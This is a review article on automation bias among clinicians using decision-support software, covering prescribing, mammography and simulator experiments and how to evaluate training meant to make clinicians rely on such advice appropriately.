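# Training clinicians against automation bias: the evidence and its limits

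## What automation bias is and what training is meant to change

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Most of the research on it comes from aviation and industrial process control. In medicine it arises with decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts, diagnoses or recommendations using fixed rules or machine learning. This software usually helps but is sometimes wrong, and hospitals, medical schools and regulators often respond to its errors by training clinicians to check its output.

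A prescribing task illustrates both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave the task to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The student reads an invented patient's short history and enters a list of medicines into a simulated prescribing system, much as a junior doctor does when a patient arrives on the ward. Suppose an alert wrongly flags a safe medicine, and the student removes it from the chart, so the patient goes without it. Following incorrect automated advice in this way is a commission error. If the same list includes a medicine that the patient must not have, and the student prescribes it because no alert appears, the student has made an omission error, missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

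When the alerts were faulty in this way, students withheld the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios and prescribed the dangerous one in 78%. Without any alerts, the same students made these errors in 7% and 49% of scenarios, so the faulty alerts account for only the increase. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious.

### How the terms differ

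Verification is checking advice against evidence that does not come from the system that gave it. The students could do this by opening the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference that the prescribing system linked to. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check. Rereading the alert is not verification, and neither is studying the heatmap that some imaging software lays over a suspicious area, since the same software produces both the heatmap and the diagnosis and can get both wrong.

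Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, whereas automation bias is using the system's output as a substitute for evidence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists the two separately in its account of how clinicians work with AI. It ties complacency to systems that rarely err, because people gradually stop looking for errors they rarely see. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist who skims every unflagged image is complacent even on a day when the software misses nothing. Lyell and colleagues point to human-factors experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

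Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. In commission errors, clinicians rely too much on something the system displayed. In omission errors, they wrongly take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite fault, rejecting advice that is right. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut the share of scenarios in which students prescribed the dangerous medicine from 49% to 8%, and in the remaining 8% the students overrode a correct alert. The benefit can be large outside the laboratory too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

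Training aims for appropriate reliance, which means clinicians get better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. This is harder than teaching them to be suspicious. A clinician who leaves a course distrusting everything the software displays will make fewer commission errors but will also lose much of the software's benefit.

### Why people lean on the machine

Human-factors researchers usually give three explanations, which are compatible with one another.

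One explanation for automation bias is that people want to save effort, and advice gives them an answer without the work of finding and weighing evidence. If this fully explains the bias, people should rely on advice more when they have less capacity to spare. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found something like this. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The experts moved further towards the AI's estimate on the half of the patches that had a time limit. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They interrupted some students during the task and gave them longer case histories with more medicines to enter, but neither change had a significant effect on commission or omission errors.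 Effort probably matters, but the bias can also occur when clinicians are not busy.

People also believe the machine is more capable than they are. This can be reasonable, since the software often has a good record and the user has often seen it. The belief also depends on how users rate their own ability. In the pathology experiment, experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. This is only an association among 28 participants, though it agrees with what several imaging studies have found about novices.

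The remaining explanation is social. People who share a task tend to feel less responsible for its outcome, and a user may treat the software as a colleague who has already looked. Current clinical work could allow this, since AHRQ describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, which leaves them as the last check. This explanation has less evidence from clinicians than the other two. None of the mammography experiments below varied who was accountable for mistakes, so they cannot separate feeling less responsible from trusting the software.

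### How large the effect is

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system and chosen its errors. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

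Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. Experience helped considerably, but even this group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most willing to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

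Every reading came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score to compare with, and the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A wrong BI-RADS category is also a broader measure of failure than a missed cancer, since it includes readers who were only one step off on the scale. And the researchers had the system err on 12 of 40 cases so that there would be enough errors to count. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments of this kind as hypothesis-generating, which seems right for the size of the effect, but it is harder to doubt that the effect exists at every level of experience.

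An older experiment on omission does have an unaided comparison. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used R2 ImageChecker, a real product of the time that placed prompts on areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty film readers from British screening centres saw the cases with the prompts, and 19 other readers later saw the same cases without the prompts. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled a woman with cancer for further tests.

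| What the software did | Number of cancers | Correct recalls without the aid | Correct recalls with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Prompted only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Placed no prompt | 9 | 46% | 21% |

For cancers with no prompt at all, the detection rate with the aid was less than half the rate without it. All 20 aided readers missed two of these cancers, while six unaided readers found one and four found the other. These two are weak examples, however, because experienced readers who looked again, knowing where the cancers were, judged them close to invisible. When Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers that were probably undetectable, the gap for unprompted cancers narrowed only slightly, with detection rates of 54% without the aid and 33% with it.

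A bigger worry is that the researchers did not randomise the readers. They designed the second arm only after the low scores in the first surprised them. This may matter, because the top row of the table shows that the aided readers did somewhat worse even on cancers that the software had prompted correctly, where the aid should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a general reluctance to recall in the aided group, a fair estimate of the harm from missing prompts is nearer 16 points (25 minus the 9 in the top row) than 25, which is still a large effect.

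Alberdi and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the aided readers were careless, because the software marked most normal mammograms as well, so the absence of prompts was some evidence against cancer. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, and the software leaves 10% of cancers and 27% of normal films unmarked, figures in line with what the paper reports for the product, then about 269 women in 1,000 have an unmarked film. Around 1 in 450 of those women has cancer, compared with 1 in 167 of all the women screened. A reader who takes some reassurance from an unmarked film is therefore reading the evidence correctly. The harm comes when reassurance replaces the search, or when the software's miss rate rises without the reader knowing. The second of these happened in the experiment. Only ten of the aided readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought that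 the software had missed cancers at the usual rate, and five found its prompts more useful than before.

Software has improved since 2004, but automation bias persists. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a current commercial system made by Lunit with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then the same cases with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases.

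The wrong prompts did no comparable damage. On 14 normal cases that the AI had flagged, specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly did not recall, rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that the system gives each prompt a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. In a normal case reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the three prompts scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area in that case without the AI, and two did with it. But all the readers used the AI in the second round, and a general drift towards recalling fewer women would also produce both the gain in specificity and the loss in sensitivity. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also notes that the study covered only one vendor, included few normal cases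 that the AI had correctly left alone, and used readers with little experience of AI. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, a far higher proportion than in routine screening.

False prompts do mislead people in other settings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. A course for a mixed department will probably need to give junior and senior staff practice on different errors.

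Some published rates look much smaller. Rosbach and colleagues found a 7% rate of automation bias in their pathology experiment, where AI support improved performance overall, and they cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. They counted only cases in which an expert was right when working alone and then switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases. These figures have different denominators, so they don't estimate the same quantity.

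### What people propose to teach

Proposals for training fall into four kinds, although real courses often mix them.

- Warnings tell users that the system errs, and sometimes in which cases. The prescribing students received one. So did the mammography readers in the 2004 experiment, who had seen examples of inappropriate prompts during an earlier trial of the same software. The paper mentions no matching examples of cancers that the software had left unmarked, which is where the readers later did worst.
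- AI literacy training covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how to evaluate their output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a call for structured teaching on common failure modes, and at least one trial has enrolled physicians with AI literacy training.
- Failure-exposure training has the trainee work through cases in which the system is wrong, with an instructor or the software revealing the error afterwards. Teaching built around discrepancies between the reader and the AI, which AuntMinnieEurope also mentions, is a close relative.
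- Drilled checking routines turn verification into a habit. A radiologist might read every image unaided and write down an impression before opening the AI's output, or finish the full search pattern whether or not a prompt appears. A prescriber might open the drug reference at every alert.

The proposals assume different causes of automation bias. Warnings and literacy courses try to correct the belief that the machine's judgment is better than the clinician's, and failure exposure tries to do the same through experience. Checking routines are designed on the assumption that people save effort, so they aim to make checks easy enough to keep doing through a long shift. The feeling of shared responsibility gets the least attention. After the 2023 mammography study, Imaging Technology News (2023) published a suggestion that users should feel accountable for their own decisions, but a hospital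 may find it easier to bring this about through its rules on who signs the report than through a course.

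## How to tell whether training has reduced over-reliance

After a course, a hospital can test what its clinicians learned, log how often they check the software's output, count how often they follow it when it is wrong, or look at what happens to patients. The earlier measures in this list are cheaper and quicker to collect but less directly related to how patients fare, and an improvement in one often doesn't lead to an improvement in the next.

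### The ladder of outcome measures

Knowledge tests and self-ratings are the weakest evidence that training has reduced over-reliance, because neither requires clinicians to make a decision after being shown wrong advice. A good test score shows that they learned the course material, and a lower trust rating shows that they now think less of the software.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. The longer text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the shorter one only introduced it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer, four of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text rated themselves better informed about how ChatGPT works and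 how to use it wisely. But they still followed 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, and with 36 students analysed, that difference could easily be due to chance. They rated their knowledge of ChatGPT's limits and risks, the topic most relevant to catching errors, hardly higher than the other group did.

Stated intentions are not much closer to behaviour, because someone can intend to be careful and still not notice a wrong answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, and their main outcome was which health questions people intended to ask.

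The next level of evidence is checking behaviour, which software can log. In the prescribing task, for example, an evaluator could record whether a student opened the drug reference for each medicine before deciding on it. Drilled routines are meant to raise the share of relevant evidence that someone opens, which is a direct measure of complacency. But opening the evidence does not show that the person took it in. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 11 people followed a wrong diagnosis in a spacecraft simulator, and five of them had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

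Time spent is harder to interpret. In the puzzle experiment, students who took longer over wrong answers followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over right answers rejected more of them (0.35). Slower students may have been better at catching errors, or just less willing to accept any answer. Eye-tracking is similarly hard to interpret. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes measuring visual attention alongside self-reported trust and reliance, but in its first experiment the easier images drew more attention than the harder ones, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis.

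Commission and omission rates measure over-reliance itself. Measuring them usually requires a wrong-advice trial, in which the researcher plants errors in the advice and counts how often participants go along with them. The two rates need separate counts because a course can change one without changing the other. A prescriber who learns to open the drug reference at every alert will make fewer commission errors, but the habit doesn't help when the software fails to flag a dangerous medicine. Lyell and colleagues included both a false alert and a missing alert in every scenario with faulty alerts, so each student could make both kinds of error on the same patient.

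A stricter measure counts only correct answers that people change to wrong ones after bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues used it in pathology and found a rate of 7%. The clinician has already got the case right, so ignorance cannot explain the error. But the measure leaves out clinicians who were undecided or wrong at first and would have reached the right answer from good evidence if they had not settled for the advice. Some answers would also change on a second reading without advice, so the measure needs a comparison group that reads the cases twice unaided.

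For estimates on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first puts the tumour cells at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. In the studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's advice. The weight does not measure whether the advice was right, so a lower weight after training could be an improvement or a loss.

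Overall accuracy is closer to what a department cares about, but it depends on much besides reliance. Puppart and Aru's students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times. Rejecting bad advice improves accuracy only if the person can then solve the problem. In the prescribing experiment, 314 of the 1,049 errors were unrelated to the faults the researchers had planted, so a course on alerts would not have prevented them. Most of these were transcription slips.

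Patient outcomes would be the strongest evidence that training works, but evaluations will rarely be able to show an effect on them. The Swedish breast screening trial, which had 105,934 participants, found 1.55 interval cancers (those that surface between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, enough to show that AI support was no worse. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial tested the software, which affected every reading in one arm. A training course changes only the minority of decisions in which the advice is wrong and the clinician would otherwise have followed it, so its effect on patients would be much harder to detect. Most evaluations will therefore have to measure error rates and infer the effect on patients from those.

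### Which comparison answers which question

A commission rate means little without a comparison. Three comparisons are common in this literature. Each suits a different question, and people often use the wrong one for theirs.

To estimate the effect of training, a study has to compare trained users with untrained ones. One trial gave wrong advice to physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. It showed that such physicians can still be misled, but Sánchez notes that it could not show whether the course had helped, because it had no untrained group. Comparing the same people before and after a course is weaker than comparing them with a separate untrained group, because they also get used to the task and the software in the meantime.

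Clinicians should be assigned to the training at random, since volunteers for a course on AI errors are probably more careful to begin with. When a hospital compares results, it should keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who clicked through the slides without reading them. Puppart and Aru dropped five participants for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds. This is understandable in a test of whether the text works on people who read it, but it removes the least diligent readers from the trained group, and a hospital's mandatory course will have many of them.

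The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' performance when the software's advice was right with their performance when it was wrong. This comparison measures how much performance depends on the software, not whether users rely on it too much. A narrower gap after training is not necessarily an improvement, since a radiologist who ignored the software completely would show no gap.

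To isolate the harm done by wrong advice, an experiment has to compare it with no advice. Lyell and colleagues gave every student scenarios of both kinds. This comparison measures the harm from bad advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

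To tell whether training has reduced this harm, an evaluator needs to compare trained and untrained users, both with wrong advice and with no advice. In the prescribing experiment, faulty alerts raised omission errors from 49% to 78%. If similar students took a course and then made these errors in 35% of scenarios without alerts and 64% with faulty ones, their errors under faulty alerts would be 14 points lower. However, the faulty alerts would still add 29 points, as they did in the experiment. The course would have taught the students pharmacology without reducing their reliance on the alerts.

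### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Puppart and Aru also measured how often students rejected ChatGPT's right answers. The untrained group rejected 19.1% of them and the trained group 36.8%, a statistically significant difference. The text lowered acceptance of right answers by about 18 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by about 7. It made students more suspicious, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

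Signal detection theory distinguishes two effects that training might have. It assumes that each piece of advice leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is, and that the user accepts any advice that seems sound enough to pass some threshold. Training might improve discrimination, so that right and wrong advice look more different to the user. Or it might only change response bias, raising the threshold so that the user rejects more advice of both kinds without getting better at spotting errors.

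Both can be calculated from two numbers, the share of right advice that users accept (H) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (F):

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a greater tendency to reject advice. If an evaluation reports only F, the rate of following wrong advice, readers cannot tell whether training improved clinicians' discrimination or made them more likely to reject advice in general.

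*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this model to analyse ten sets of human decisions made with AI advice, four of them from skin cancer diagnosis and colonoscopy. Accepting more of the AI's advice generally improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and accepting less generally improves them when the person is more accurate. So whether a course should make clinicians warier depends on how accurate the clinicians and the software are.

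People in those ten datasets were already wary of the AI. When their own answer conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, and they kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. Conflicts in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and conflicts in which it was wrong made up 13%. In every 100 decisions, people therefore rejected about 14 correct answers from the AI and abandoned about 3 correct answers of their own. Training them to be more sceptical would have targeted the smaller problem and made the larger one worse. These figures leave out anyone who hadn't formed a view before seeing the advice, among whom automation bias is probably worst. But the same pattern appears in controlled studies of second-opinion systems cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues,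 2026), in which discarding correct advice was the more common and more consequential failure.

Attempts to make people more suspicious of AI advice have not worked well either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants in an image classification task to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The quality of the advice dropped partway through the task. According to a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, the instruction did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also warns that interventions against over-reliance on language models can increase under-reliance.

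Sometimes the software gives clinicians no advice to reject, as when a mammography aid leaves an image unmarked. The evaluator can then apply the same analysis to the clinical decision, which here is whether to recall the woman. If training leads readers to recall more women, they will catch more of the cancers that the software missed. But if they also recall more healthy women, they may only have lowered their threshold, the amount of evidence they require before recalling someone. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for measuring the threshold separately when evaluating decision aids, because performance figures can conceal a change in it.

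### How the error rate can reverse the verdict

In an invented example, clinicians follow wrong advice 70% of the time and reject right advice 5% of the time before a course. Afterwards, they follow wrong advice 50% of the time and reject right advice 10% of the time. Each of these acts is an error, and the clinicians make no others. The table gives the number of errors in 1,000 cases. Each sum lists errors from following wrong advice first, then errors from rejecting right advice.

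| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 + 45 = 115 | 50 + 90 = 140 |
| 20% | 140 + 40 = 180 | 100 + 80 = 180 |
| 30% | 210 + 35 = 245 | 150 + 70 = 220 |
| 50% | 350 + 25 = 375 | 250 + 50 = 300 |

The same course, with the same effect on behaviour, raises errors by more than a fifth when 10% of the advice is wrong and cuts them by a fifth when half is wrong. When a share *w* of the advice is wrong, training prevents errors in 20% of the wrong-advice cases, or 0.20*w* of all cases, and adds errors in 5% of the right-advice cases, or 0.05(1 − *w*) of all cases. These effects cancel out when 0.25*w* = 0.05, which means 20% of the advice is wrong. More generally, if training makes clinicians follow wrong advice less often by *a* percentage points and reject right advice more often by *b* percentage points, total errors stay the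 same when the share of wrong advice is *b* / (*a* + *b*).

This course improves discrimination slightly, raising d′ from 1.12 to 1.28. But c moves further, from −1.08 to −0.64, and when wrong advice is rare, the extra suspicion causes more errors than the better discrimination prevents.

Experiments usually use error rates above the break-even point, which makes training look more useful than it would be in practice. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in their test cases. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were faulty in half of the scenarios that had them, and in the puzzle experiment half the answers were wrong. In a trial with errors planted in a third or half of the cases, the invented course would appear to succeed, but a hospital whose software is wrong one time in ten would make more mistakes after adopting it. The Estonian text fails even at the high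 error rates used in experiments. Its sample was too small for the results to be relied on, but taken at face value, they imply that the text would break even only if about 71% of the advice were wrong.

The remedy is to report both rates separately and recalculate the total at the error rate of the software in use. That rate can be high. Sánchez describes an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals, in which about 88% of the alerts were false. More suspicion of those alerts could do more good than harm, but it would not help clinicians catch the two thirds of sepsis episodes that the model missed.

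The recalculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are in medicine. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even point for the invented course drops from an error rate of 20% to about 8%, so the course is worthwhile at 10%. The weight is a clinical judgment that someone should make before the results come in.

The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way whether errors are common or rare, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate automation makes people more likely to miss its failures. The 70% and 50% come from an experiment in which the software often erred. Both might be higher in a clinic where the software is nearly always right, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the difference between them would remain.

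### Other threats to validity

Most wrong-advice trials use vignettes, short written cases with the relevant facts already selected. In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues asked students to treat each case as a real patient, but mistakes had no consequences. They conclude that true rates in clinical settings cannot be inferred from the results. Vignettes also make verification easier. The drug reference was one click away in the experiment, while a prescriber on a real ward may have to telephone a pharmacist or find an old set of notes. People who follow a checking routine in the simulator may soon abandon it when checking takes that much effort.

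The choice of participants also matters. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI assistance and found that many set tasks with no real-world context or did not test the people who would use the system. They think such gaps help explain why some studies find strong automation bias and others find little or none. A study of school students solving maths puzzles can show that a literacy text can increase suspicion without improving the ability to tell good advice from bad, but it is a poor guide to the size of that effect among radiologists.

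Over-reliance probably also looks smaller in experiments than it is in ordinary work, because people who know that they are in a study of AI advice will look for errors, and planted errors are often frequent enough to notice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of warned participants and 81.6% of unwarned participants said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results.

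This problem is worse when trained users are compared with untrained ones, because the course reveals what the test is about. Someone who has just spent an hour learning about automation bias will guess that some of the AI suggestions in the test cases are wrong. The trained group may do better for that reason alone. Puppart and Aru tried to prevent this by presenting their experiment as a study of motivation in solving puzzles and by giving the untrained group a text about ChatGPT too. But that text took under a minute to read, while the trained group's took more than four. A hospital could do better by giving the comparison group an equally long course on another aspect of the software, such as how to use its menus.

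Testing straight after the course can make training look more effective than it is. Puppart and Aru's students read the text, answered a few questions about it and went directly to the puzzles, and participants in the spacecraft simulator worked with the computer's diagnoses for two hours at most. Clinicians return from a course to software that may be right for days at a time, and each correct suggestion gives them a little more reason to stop checking. A same-day test measures what they can do while the warning is fresh. To find out whether they still check, the evaluator has to test them again after weeks of ordinary use, preferably without announcing which cases are the test.

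## Telling users that the computer errs, and letting them experience it

Since the 1990s, human-factors researchers have tested ways of training people against automation bias, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They compare how groups prepared in different ways, for example by hearing a warning or by seeing the computer fail, respond when the computer gives wrong advice. Most participants were university students, some were professional pilots, and none were clinicians. The experiments are good evidence of which kinds of training can change behaviour and which errors each kind affects, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a ward.

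### Teaching people about the bias

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that all their other instruments were always accurate.

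Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

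These students knew that the aid could be wrong. When Skitka asked them afterwards how reliable it had been, they estimated about 81%, below the true figure of 94%. Yet they had followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate. Some of their underestimate may have come from errors they noticed while using the aid. Even so, the result casts doubt on any course that aims only to convince people that software makes mistakes, because these students already believed that.

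In a follow-up experiment, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared students working alone with students working in pairs, and taught some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as individuals did.

A plausible reason the lesson worked on only one kind of error is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen, and seeing it can remind someone of the lesson just when they need it. An event that the aid misses gives no such reminder, and the only way to catch it is to keep watching the gauges through long stretches when nothing is wrong.

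Professionals seem to have gained even less than the students. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots explicit training about the bias and on-screen prompts to verify what the automation told them, and found no effect of either. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, cite this study as evidence that complacency and automation bias are persistent and hard to avoid. The pilots may have been harder to influence because they had spent years with automation that nearly always worked, whereas the students were new to theirs. Clinicians who have used the same software for years are more like the pilots.

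Researchers have also tried making people answer for their decisions. In a 2000 experiment with 181 participants, again students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable. That comparison came from a later analysis of the data, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

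Together, the two results suggest that hospital rules about who signs the report may not reduce over-reliance. Such rules make someone accountable on paper, but the pilots in the 1998 study did not change their behaviour when researchers made them accountable in much the same way. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming cues that had never been there, so a log of what clinicians opened is a better record of whether they checked the evidence than their own answers after a case.

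More practice, another obvious remedy, has not worked well. In 2001, Singh and colleagues gave people 60 minutes of extra practice with an automated system and found no benefit. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that both experts and novices show it. These findings are less surprising if the system makes no errors during the practice.

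Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention, which suggests training people in how to divide it. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks at once while the instructor changes which task matters most. Metzger and colleagues tried this with automated monitoring in 2000. The approach is reasonable for clinicians who have to read alerts while doing other tasks, but one laboratory study is not enough evidence to base a course on.

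### A simulator in which the aid can fail

The best-controlled evidence on exposing users to automation failures comes from a series of experiments by a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system called AutoCAMS. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within set limits and normally runs without intervention. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, proposes a repair. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the fault remains, so the operator soon discovers the mistake.

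To check a diagnosis, the operator clicks on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Two to four of these are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. Each stays visible for only ten seconds after a click, so the log records which evidence the operator opened before deciding. The aid can fail to report a fault or name the wrong one, so researchers can provoke omission and commission errors separately. The operator also has to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, which leaves less attention for checking.

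The participants were engineering students who first spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid, so they had the skill to catch its mistakes. The researchers then introduced the aid, warned that it could fail and told everyone to cross-check it. Every group using the aid heard this warning, so the experiments can show what experience of failure adds to a warning, but not how much a warning helps compared with none.

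Users who were only warned that the computer could err still made many errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom used one of three versions of an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave a wrong diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed. The rate ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions, which differed in how much of the repair they took over, but the differences were not significant. Only one of the 14 students who worked without an aid got the same fault wrong.

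On the earlier faults, these students, who had been told to check, opened more than 90% of the readings they needed. Of the 18 who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. The warning had apparently got the students to check routinely, or at least had not stopped them, but many still missed what the readings showed.

### Distrust of the function that failed

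Bahner and colleagues summarise one of the Berlin group's earlier training experiments with false diagnoses, which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006. Some students received false diagnoses from the aid during training, while others only heard that failures might occur. In the test afterwards, the students who had received false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they did not look at the system any more often when the aid was reporting no fault.

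This kind of training mainly improved checking, and it is less certain that it reduced commission errors. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which 21% of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few for a useful comparison of error rates between trained and untrained groups. These participants tended to check less than the others, so training that improves checking could plausibly prevent some of these errors. But exposure to false diagnoses did not completely remove complacency.

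Bahner and colleagues then ran the complementary experiment, in which the aid missed faults during training but never misdiagnosed one. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. The students practised with the aid on ten faults over three 20-minute units. For half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done, so nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

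The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning (80%) failed to notice that fault before a reading went outside its limits, compared with two of the eleven (18%) who had experienced misses in training. With groups this small, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. The students who had experienced misses had also checked the system more often while no alarm was on, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

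The aid missed another fault three faults later. This time 22% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice it, compared with 18% of the others. The untrained students had learned about as much from a single miss during work as the others had from the training. In this experiment, then, the training protected people against the first failure but made little difference after that.

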